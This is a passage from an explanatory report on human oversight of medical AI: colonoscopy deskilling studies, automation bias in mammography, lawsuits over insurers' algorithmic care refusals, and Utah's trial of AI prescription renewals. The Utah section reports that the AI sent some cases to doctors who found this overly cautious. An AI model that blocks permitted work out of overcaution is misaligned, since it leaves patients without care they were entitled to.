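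Four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. It then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers later used the records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, to give staff time to get used to the software. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

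Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The difference of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for age and sex, and the rate fell at all four centres. When the AI was on, the rate was 25.3 per cent, no better than the doctors' rate before they had the software.

If the software caused the fall, the usual trials of AI in colonoscopy may exaggerate its benefits. Those trials compare examinations with and without AI, often by doctors who do both. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that these doctors may do worse than usual without AI, so part of the measured benefit may come from the software making up for skill they have lost.

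The study cannot establish that cause. It had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The new patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the records did not capture. The doctors may also have been more rushed, but the researchers had no data on how long each bowel inspection took.

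There are also reasons to doubt the size of the fall. The highest starting rate at any centre, 39.7 per cent, fell by 12.1 percentage points, but an unusually high rate over three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, regardless of the equipment used. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). However, the second group of patients included more men, who have more adenomas, so one might have expected the rate to rise. In a December 2025 reply to letters about the paper, Budzyń and two coauthors called their work hypothesis-generating.

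### Attempts to repeat the finding

A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent for the six experienced doctors, and 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent for the seven inexperienced ones. Neither group's rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

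Yuichi Mori co-wrote both the Polish and the Norwegian papers, so the disagreement is not between rival camps. Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in design. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any harm might therefore be a temporary lapse in vigilance that ends once doctors stop using the software.

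That explanation fits less well with *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a Japanese study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025). The researchers compared 4,712 matched examinations over three years at a centre that used AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, and doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve.

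Neither study rules out a loss of skill. Some of the inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists performed fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced ones found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. In Japan, three years of ordinary practice could have hidden a small decline. Still, the two studies are larger and longer than the Polish one, and they make a general loss of skill among experienced endoscopists look less likely than it did in 2025.

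Trainees may be different, because they could fail to learn a skill in the first place. The little evidence available is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI had better quality measures when they later worked independently, but the study included only six endoscopists.

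### What keeps the check independent

The most direct remedy for deference is to have the doctor record her own reading before she sees the machine's. She cannot defer to an answer she has not seen, so whether she catches what the machine missed depends on her own skill. ScreenTrustCAD followed this principle by keeping the AI's results from its radiologists. Examinations above a set risk score went to a consensus conference even if no radiologist had picked them out. Two radiologists plus an independent AI reading did better than two radiologists alone.

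That arrangement saves no human work, which is a serious drawback where radiologists are scarce. Replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI would save one human reading per examination, and in ScreenTrustCAD this found at least about as many cancers as the usual pair. But somebody still has to settle disagreements between the AI and the remaining radiologist, and a radiologist who reads without AI support can take some seconds longer on each examination.

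Requiring the radiologist to record her judgement before seeing the software's may add less work than it seems. Most of MASAI's saving in work came from sending mammograms to one radiologist instead of two, as the figure of 1.1 readings suggests, and this rule would leave that saving largely intact. MASAI did not test such a rule. The software's sorting would also have to be hidden from the radiologist, because if she knew that she was the only one reading a mammogram, she could tell that the software had rated it below high risk.

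A doctor who records a first reading may still abandon it after seeing the AI's output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms unaided and then reassessed them with the AI's output. They changed some BI-RADS categories because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than their own judgement. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. The software is meant to help doctors catch what they overlook, but changes based on trust look more like automation bias. If a hospital keeps both readings, it can at least measure how often its doctors change their minds and later check whether they were right to.

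Training seems a cheaper remedy, but the one trial Sánchez found is discouraging. Forty-four doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through clinical cases with help from a language model. Those who received deliberately flawed suggestions still reasoned less accurately. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Dratsch has proposed showing users how confident the system is in its answer. Sánchez warns that after-the-fact explanations can increase doctors' trust without making them better at spotting errors.

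To address the loss of skill, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In their letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which has the same title as the Polish study, they argue that doctors may just be shifting their attention, for instance from watching each frame to exposing the whole bowel lining, and that this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the software fails. The Polish study did not measure where the doctors' attention went.

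The audits would show a hospital whether it has a problem. The case for switching the AI off is weaker, because the Polish endoscopists still did nearly half of their procedures without it after it was introduced. If the software did erode their vigilance, that much unaided work did not prevent it. Patients examined on days when the AI was off would also go without whatever help it gives.

The order of the readings also matters for accountability. Sánchez notes that a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for a misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring information. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor in a patient's care, according to an opinion article that Sánchez cites. If the file holds only a final answer that matches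 the machine's, a court cannot tell whether the doctor examined the images and agreed or merely accepted the result. The same problem can arise when a judge sees a risk score before forming a view of the defendant. A law that requires human oversight does not solve it unless somebody also records the person's judgement before they see the machine's output.

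## Insurers' algorithms and the doctor's signature on refusals of care

A hospital that uses AI in cancer screening wants its radiologists to catch the software's mistakes. A health insurer has less reason to want that, because it has to pay for the treatment whenever its doctor overrules a refusal. American insurers often decide whether to pay before or during treatment, and refuse when they consider the care medically unnecessary. The doctor who signs the refusal works for the insurer and usually has never met the patient, so even before insurers used software, the two had little personal relationship. The patient can still expect that someone with medical training has looked at her case and will be accountable for the decision.

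### A discharge date from six million patients

The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020 for $2.5 billion. It concerns post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that follow a hospital stay. The patients belong to Medicare Advantage, the private plans that older Americans can choose instead of traditional Medicare, the government's own insurance. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and the estates of patients who have died describe the program's work like this:

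1. It takes the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function.
2. It compares them with those of similar patients in a database of six million.
3. It estimates what care the patient will need, how long the stay will last and when it should end.
4. The insurer stops paying at about that date. If the program predicts that the patient needs no post-acute care, it recommends refusing the request in advance.

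UnitedHealth denies this description too, so every step in it remains an allegation. If the description is accurate, the method resembles Burgess's parole count, which also used other people's records to forecast one person's future. Meehl's evidence gives no reason to assume that such a forecast is worse than a doctor's.

The problem is using a forecast as a limit. Suppose half of all patients with a certain profile can go home by day 17. A program that predicts 17 days for each of them is correct about the median, but an insurer that stops paying on day 17 cuts off the other half too early. Someone therefore has to check whether each patient is ready to go home.

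The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth stopped its staff from doing so. Citing the health news site STAT, they allege that the company set targets to keep stays in skilled nursing facilities (nursing homes that provide medical care and therapy) within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so if the target applied to each patient, a reviewer could not add a day to such a stay. If it applied to an average over many patients, a reviewer could give some patients more time only by giving others less.

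### What UnitedHealth disputes

According to the complaint, Gene Lokken, from Wisconsin, was 91 when he fell at home in May 2022. UnitedHealth accepts that he went into hospital that month and that his medical records show a fractured leg and ankle. It also accepts that it covered his care from 1 to 20 July but not afterwards. The plaintiffs say he had received only two and a half weeks of physical therapy when the coverage ended, and that the company did not review the therapist's notes of his weakness. They say his family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in July 2023.

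UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies that the company ignored the records and rejects nearly every allegation about the program. Outside the pleadings, the company's Optum division calls nH Predict a care-support tool that does not decide claims, according to a law firm's account of the case, ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports the company's position that medical directors make the decisions.

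| Point in dispute | Plaintiffs allege | UnitedHealth answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The program replaces doctors' judgement | Physicians decide on medical necessity |
| Staff discretion | Targets and discipline bind staff to the prediction | Denied |
| Reversals | Appeals overturn more than 90% of refusals | Denied; the figure appears to describe the whole market |
| After a successful appeal | Staff immediately issue a new refusal | Denied |

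Both accounts of who decides could be true, because a physician may sign every refusal while the program supplies the date and the employer discourages choosing a different one. The dispute is about whether the physician's review was nominal, in the sense used for cancer screening, and a signature is not enough evidence to decide this.

Glennette Kell, who had pins in her leg and could not walk, says that after each refusal she asked which doctor had decided she no longer needed care. She alleges that the company would not tell her. If that is right, a doctor's approval did not give her anyone who could explain the decision, though she could still sue the company.

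### The case in late 2026

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because the federal Medicare Act displaces state law on the same subject. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing survived. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Tunheim wrote that the court would only have to investigate "whether UHC complied with its own written documents" (quoted in Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025).

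At trial, the court would therefore have to decide whether the company kept a promise, but not whether nH Predict is accurate or whether an insurer may let software refuse care. Another insurer might avoid the same claim by promising less.

UnitedHealth wanted the exchange of evidence to deal first with whether the program had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases. The court refused, and on 9 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company to produce a much wider range of material, some of it going back to January 2017. According to ArentFox Schiff, this includes performance reviews and pay data for the medical directors and care coordinators, documents about the company's internal AI review board, and contact details for the staff who took part in refusing care to 300 patients. Such records could show whether doctors who disagreed with the program were penalised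 for it.

Elkins cited a Senate subcommittee's October 2024 finding that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The finding is the subcommittee's, not the court's. It cannot separate the effect of the nH Predict program from that of naviHealth, the company that came with it, and a higher refusal rate does not show how many refusals were wrong.

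The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their plans, because they would not have paid the same premiums had they known that a program would replace the promised human review. On this theory of damages, even a member whose refusal was medically correct lost money. UnitedHealth replies with the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits that challenge prices filed with a regulator. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the company to add that defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to its *Minute Entry* (2026).

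No court has yet found that nH Predict decided anyone's claim. UnitedHealth noted in its September answer that the court had not certified a class. Certification would let the named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for requesting certification and said the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027. Those dates may have changed, since Georgetown Law lists a further scheduling order dated 18 September.

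### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The public record in Lokken does not yet show how long UnitedHealth's doctors spent on a refusal, but journalists obtained a figure for Cigna, another large insurer. In March 2023 ProPublica described PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", a system that checks each billed test or procedure against the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for it. The system flags claims that do not match, and a Cigna doctor can sign the refusals in batches. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

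That comes to 100 hours of doctors' time for 300,000 refusals. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full time for the two months. The doctors might have opened a few files and clicked through the rest, but if reading a file takes even two minutes, they could have read at most one in a hundred.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx is a simple sorting tool that does not use AI and speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests. It added that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it.

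Part of this reply is persuasive. Checking whether two codes match may need no medical judgement, and a refusal after a blood test does less harm than one that sends a patient home from rehabilitation. But the patient may still have to pay the bill, and if the check is clerical, the doctor's signature implies a medical judgement that the check didn't require. The absence of AI also matters for the wider complaint about machines, because a list of codes and a button were enough to make nominal review possible on this scale.

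Patients are suing Cigna in California over the system. A *Minute Order* (2026) in that case gave the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to move for class certification. Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, also faces a class action, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry.

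### Ten thousand refusals

Insurers can answer that a hasty refusal is not final, because the patient can appeal. In Medicare Advantage, she appeals first to the insurer and then to an independent review organisation, which can restore her cover. She can then ask the same organisation to reconsider its decision, and after that she can appeal to an administrative law judge and then to the Medicare Appeals Council. Both sides in Lokken agree that these five stages exist.

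They disagree about how well the stages work. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* alleges that about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal and that more than 90 per cent of refusals are reversed on appeal. The 0.2 per cent comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021, a different kind of insurance, and the plaintiffs offer the 90 per cent "upon information and belief", a lawyer's phrase for something they expect to prove later. HEALTH CARE un-covered give figures for Medicare Advantage itself in 2023: patients appealed about 12 per cent of refused requests, and more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. For 10,000 refusals, the two sets of figures (rounding the success rates to 90 and 80 per cent) give:

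| | Complaint's figures | Medicare Advantage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who appeal | 20 | 1,200 |
| Appeals that succeed | 18 | 960 |
| Appeals that fail | 2 | 240 |
| Refusals that nobody challenges | 9,980 | 8,800 |

The plaintiffs call the program's error rate 90 per cent. Their figures do not support that, because the 90 per cent describes 20 patients and says nothing about the other 9,980. Let *a* be the share of refusals that patients appeal, *r* the share of those appeals that succeed, and *u* the unknown share of unchallenged refusals that were wrong. If every successful appeal exposes a wrong refusal and every failed one a right refusal, the error rate among all refusals is:

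*ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*

With the complaint's figures, this is 0.0018 + 0.998*u*, which can be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent. With the Medicare Advantage figures, the range is still 9.6 to 97.6 per cent.

The refusals that patients don't appeal may differ from those they do. Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, so the reversal rate would overstate how many of the other refusals were wrong. But some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal. Carol Clemens, one of the plaintiffs, could speak only a few words when UnitedHealth stopped paying for her rehabilitation, according to the complaint. She did appeal, but a patient in her condition without relatives might not have.

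A successful appeal also doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong. New medical records may have arrived, or the insurer may have given way because a hearing would cost more than the care. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth usually does not contest appeals that reach a judge. If so, some refusals were reversed because the company did not defend them. The plaintiffs' own appeals also had mixed results. Kell won one appeal to an independent reviewer and lost the next, while reviewers rejected three appeals by Clemens and four by another plaintiff, Frank Perry. Either many of those refusals were defensible or the independent reviewers made mistakes too, and both possibilities make reversals weaker evidence of error.

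Even so, appeals are not an adequate safeguard. If only one in ten unchallenged refusals were wrong, the complaint's figures would imply 1,016 wrong refusals in every 10,000, and appeals would correct 18 of them, less than 2 per cent. On the same assumption, the Medicare Advantage figures imply 1,840 wrong refusals in every 10,000, and appeals would correct 960, about half. If half of the unchallenged refusals were wrong, appeals would correct 0.4 per cent of wrong refusals on the complaint's figures and 18 per cent on the Medicare Advantage figures.

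Appeals also put little financial pressure on the insurer. When it loses, it generally pays for care that it owed anyway, so a wrong refusal adds only some administrative expense and perhaps harms its reputation. Meanwhile the patient has to leave care or pay for it. Kell's reviewer restored her cover on 27 September 2023, one day after the company had issued a second refusal for the following period. She says she spent about $10,000 to stay.

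A wrong refusal of care may never be counted as an error, whereas a missed breast cancer is often discovered later and recorded. If a patient is refused care, goes home and falls, the records may show only the fall. An insurer or regulator could estimate *u*, the share of unchallenged refusals that were wrong, by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of them. Four hundred files would be enough to estimate it to within about five percentage points.

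### Reserving the refusal for a professional

California responded with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. Insurers may use software to review requests, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The act also bars tools from basing a decision solely on group data, which is close to what the plaintiffs say nH Predict does.

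Other states followed with different wording, and the differences matter:

- Nebraska's law of 2025 says that an AI-based algorithm may not be the *sole* basis for refusing care as medically unnecessary. A doctor's quick click might be enough to satisfy it.
- Texas, also in 2025, barred automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly", and allowed its insurance commissioner to inspect how companies use them.
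- Arizona passed a law in 2025, with effect from mid-2026, that requires the insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

These laws might not have helped Gene Lokken. Tunheim's ruling shows how readily the Medicare Act displaces state rules for Medicare Advantage, the market where nH Predict is used. Under federal guidance from February 2024, Medicare Advantage plans must base their decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, not on an algorithm that ignores them. But the Lokken plaintiffs are suing over a contract, and a patient may have no direct way to enforce that guidance in court.

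The federal government has brought a similar arrangement into traditional Medicare, which had seldom required approval in advance. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports fewer than 400,000 such reviews in traditional Medicare in 2023, against nearly 50 million in the private plans. The six-year pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected services that the government considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some nerve stimulators. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. The companies receive a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for quality, so the clinician who is supposed to check the AI works for a company that earns more when a refusal stands.

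### Whether the rules would catch a quick signature

A doctor already signed every PxDx refusal, so a law that required only a licensed human's sign-off would have allowed the system. The Californian and Arizonan wording is better because it requires the doctor to consider the patient's history and circumstances, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. A doctor who signed that fast would be breaking the rule. Such breaches are hard to detect, however, because a refusal letter looks the same whether the review took one second or twenty minutes, and none of these laws sets a minimum review time.

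A minimum review time would be easy to evade, since a doctor can leave a file open while she does something else. Time records are more useful for exposing the worst cases. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in a minute cannot have examined them, and an inspector with access to the logs could quickly identify her. ProPublica learned of Cigna's average review time from internal documents, and the Lokken plaintiffs had to litigate for more than two years before a court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over its reviewers' performance records. Regulators with inspection powers could routinely request both.

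An inspector could not tell from logs whether a doctor had read the file for ten minutes and then deferred to the predicted date, as some radiologists deferred to wrong suggestions. To detect this, an insurer would have to record the doctor's own estimate of the end date before showing her the program's. An inspector could then compare both with the date in the refusal letter and see how often she adopted the program's date over her own. If she did so in nearly every disagreement, the inspector would have grounds to ask what happens to reviewers who keep their own estimates.

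## Utah's trial of prescriptions renewed by AI

California and Arizona responded to insurers' software by requiring a clinician's own judgement, but Utah is testing the opposite policy. In January 2026 the state announced a trial in which an AI system built by Doctronic, a New York company, renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Doctors check every renewal in advance at first, later check them only afterwards, and finally check only a sample. If the trial runs its full course, the system will go from advising doctors to making the decision itself.

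A wrong renewal leaves the patient taking a drug that may no longer be safe, whereas the danger in the insurers' case is that a program wrongly refuses care and leaves the patient untreated.

### From pill bottle to pharmacy

Suppose a woman has run out of lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. The contract between the state and the company, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out what happens next:

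1. The website tells her that she is dealing with AI, how the company will use her data and where she can complain.
2. She opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside verification company.
3. She photographs an old prescription label or her pill bottle. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to hers.
4. The software looks her up in Surescripts, a national database of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.
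5. The chatbot asks why she takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
6. The software compares her answers with clinical guidelines. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.
7. In the first phase, a doctor reviews each recommended renewal before the pharmacy receives it. A label tells the pharmacist that AI produced the renewal, and the pharmacist can refer it back to a doctor.

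The patient can ask for a human doctor at any point. The system is not allowed to start a new treatment or change a dose. It relies on what the patient reports. Drug Topics (2026) points out that the system cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, whereas a pharmacist can.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including statins, diabetes tablets, antidepressants, inhalers, contraceptives and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, and the company also left out injectable drugs. According to the May 2026 *Policy Memorandum* from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the trial, the list also leaves out short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

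The last exclusion is doubtful. The same memorandum says that kidney tests are relevant to metformin and liver tests to statins, and both kinds of drug are on the list. It also proposes requiring current laboratory results before the system renews the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. This weakens the Office's argument that the system can manage without a patient's full medical record, because that argument relies on the exclusion.

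### What the state waived

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under supervision while the authorities relax certain rules for a limited time. Utah's legislature created one for AI in 2024. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs it but, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, cannot grant an exemption without the agency that regulates the industry. For Doctronic, that was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses doctors. The Office had previously made agreements covering a mental health app for teenagers and software that helps to diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance*.

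Under the agreement with Doctronic, the Division promised not to enforce certain rules, chiefly the ban on practising without a licence, while the company keeps to the terms. Utah did not give Doctronic a medical licence. Federal law still applies, and patients keep their rights to sue. The agreement, signed in October 2025, lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more. Either the Office or Doctronic may end it at any time.

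The main safeguard is review by doctors, which the agreement reduces in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals, sampled monthly |

Doctronic must send the Office monthly reports showing how many requests the AI approved and refused, and how often doctors agreed with it. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of. The agreement lists the measures for each phase, such as the rate of agreement between doctors and the AI, but sets no required level for any of them.

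The change between the first two phases matters most, because a doctor who spots a mistake in phase one can stop the prescription, but in phase two the patient may already have taken the tablets. In phase three, the monthly sample would miss at least nine in ten wrong renewals, although a patient, a pharmacist or the software's own monitoring might still catch some.

### Whether a doctor was involved

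Some early reports implied that the last phase had already begun. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, relaying a report by Politico, described renewals "without physician involvement", although it later mentioned that doctors were reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. (The agreement specifies the first 250 patients.) Straight Arrow News reported that no doctor reviewed renewals. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) correctly reported that humans would oversee the early ones.

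The Associated Press reported in July, in a story carried by KSL, that doctors were reviewing every refill order and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. That had not happened by August, when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described the trial as still in its first phase. In October the Hungarian news site Origo, in *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), reported that a doctor still had to approve each recommended renewal. For most of its first year, therefore, the trial tested the AI under a doctor's review and produced no evidence about how it works without one.

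### The state's first results

The state published results from the first five months in May. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. It passed the other 28 per cent of cases to a doctor, who thought this appropriate 69 per cent of the time. For 1,000 requests, those rates would give:

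| AI's action | Doctor's opinion | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information first | 65 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Found this overly cautious | 87 |

The second row matters most for safety because those renewals would have gone straight to a pharmacy in a later phase. A second doctor reviewed these cases and usually agreed with the AI. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors approved 97 per cent of the AI's recommendations, which leaves about 22 requests per 1,000 where neither did.

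The 97 per cent figure is biased in the system's favour, because only the disagreements received a second opinion. A second doctor might also have objected to some of the 655 renewals that the first one accepted. The reviewers worked for Doctronic. They relied on the information that the AI had collected, so they could easily miss a problem it had not asked about. They were also reviewing a proposed renewal, which could lead to the automation bias found among radiologists. The agreement does not require doctors to reach their own view before they see the AI's. The state has since begun an independent review.

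In its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also reported on safety after about three months. Nobody had reported a serious incident, and Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between its system and doctors as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to mislead the system found possible weaknesses, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

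This is reassuring about common problems but much less so about rare ones. If none of *n* patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still, with 95 per cent confidence, be as high as about 3/*n*. For the 250 patients in phase one, that is 1.2 per cent, or one patient in 83. The first two phases together total 1,250 patients, and even if none were seriously injured, that would rule out only rates above about one in 400. In phase one the doctors may also have prevented harm that the AI would otherwise have caused.

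The system may also change between phases. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. The Office says it is in no hurry to reduce that caution. If the company makes the system more lenient, the phase one results will come from an earlier version.

### Five hundred urgent-care cases

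Before the trial, Doctronic's main evidence was a comparison of its AI with doctors in 500 remote urgent-care consultations. According to the company's proposal to the state, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 per cent of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 per cent. Doctronic cites the second figure in its *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* to promote the refill service. Company scientists wrote the paper on the comparison, with Oskowitz and his co-founder Matt Pavelle among its authors, and the Associated Press reported that nobody had independently reviewed it.

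The AI and the doctor differed on the most likely diagnosis in about 95 cases, but their treatment plans differed in only four. In at least 91 cases, they counted as agreeing on treatment despite having different diagnoses. Agreement on treatment was therefore a fairly easy test to pass, though different diagnoses can reasonably lead to the same plan. Two different viral infections, for example, may both call for rest and fluids.

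Even a perfect score in urgent care would be weak evidence that the system can handle renewals. An urgent care doctor has to work out what is causing a new complaint, while a doctor renewing a prescription already knows the drug and has to check whether anything has changed since it was last prescribed, such as failing kidneys, a pregnancy or a stomach ulcer. The patient may feel well and have nothing to report. Because most renewals are appropriate, a system that approved all of them would agree with doctors most of the time but miss the patients whom the check is meant to protect.

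Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. The state could have tested the AI on old refill requests, without sending anything to a pharmacy, and compared its answers with what doctors had decided and what later happened to the patients.

### The licensing board asks for a halt

Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the trial's immediate suspension. Their letter is dated 20 April (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026), although the Associated Press dates it to March. The members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that each refill calls for a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

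Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, gave the example of blood thinners, which are on the list and become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer or another source of internal bleeding. He often finds after six months that a patient's medical situation has changed.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. They mainly argued that the trial already met the standard of care because a licensed doctor was reviewing every refill. That justifies phase one but does not answer the board's objection to phases two and three, in which the pharmacy would receive the prescription before any doctor had seen it.

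The Associated Press also reported that a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the programme. AI specialists may be good at finding faults in the software, but deciding whether a patient can safely continue a blood thinner takes medical knowledge. The Office has since set up a working group with the licensing board, and a presentation by the State of Utah lists clinicians among the members of a new advisory group on AI in health care.

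Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank, attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' economic fears. Legislators in several states have used the institute's template for bills to license AI medical services. Doctors and Doctronic both have a financial interest in the matter, but the state's own experts accepted some of the medical objections. In its May memorandum the Office recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. It also proposed questions about bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners, and a visit to a doctor at around day 90. The Associated Press later confirmed that the state had removed a heart-rhythm drug.

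The protest also seems to have affected later trials. In October Utah approved three more, including one of a Nolla Health app that writes first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Nolla met the licensing board before approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, 2026). Before the company can move to lighter review, its AI must agree with the reviewing doctors at least 95 per cent of the time and never miss a case that rules out the drug (the law firm Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). Doctronic's 91 per cent would fall short of that 95 per cent, although its drugs are mostly riskier than acne cream.

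### The case for access

The state compares the AI with how patients get refills now. In its memorandum, the Office points out that a doctor covering for a colleague often works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists may already supply an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval, and telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose records they have never seen. A chatbot that asks eight sets of questions may examine a case more carefully than a busy doctor who approves the refill without looking at the file.

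The Office itself explains why the comparison is limited. A pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and may remember her. An emergency doctor can examine her, and usually prescribes for a short illness. Treating long-term disease depends most on how test results and symptoms change over time. The database Doctronic consults lists the drugs the patient collected, but not her laboratory results or her doctor's notes. The Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full records or accept a free video appointment, but decided against making either compulsory because that would shut out some of the people the trial is meant to help.

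Many people in Utah could benefit from easier renewals. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1 per cent of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and Doctronic's proposal says that all but five counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of their area. Research cited by the Office associates missed medication with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. A patient who would otherwise go without blood pressure tablets for a month might be better off with a slightly less careful renewal.

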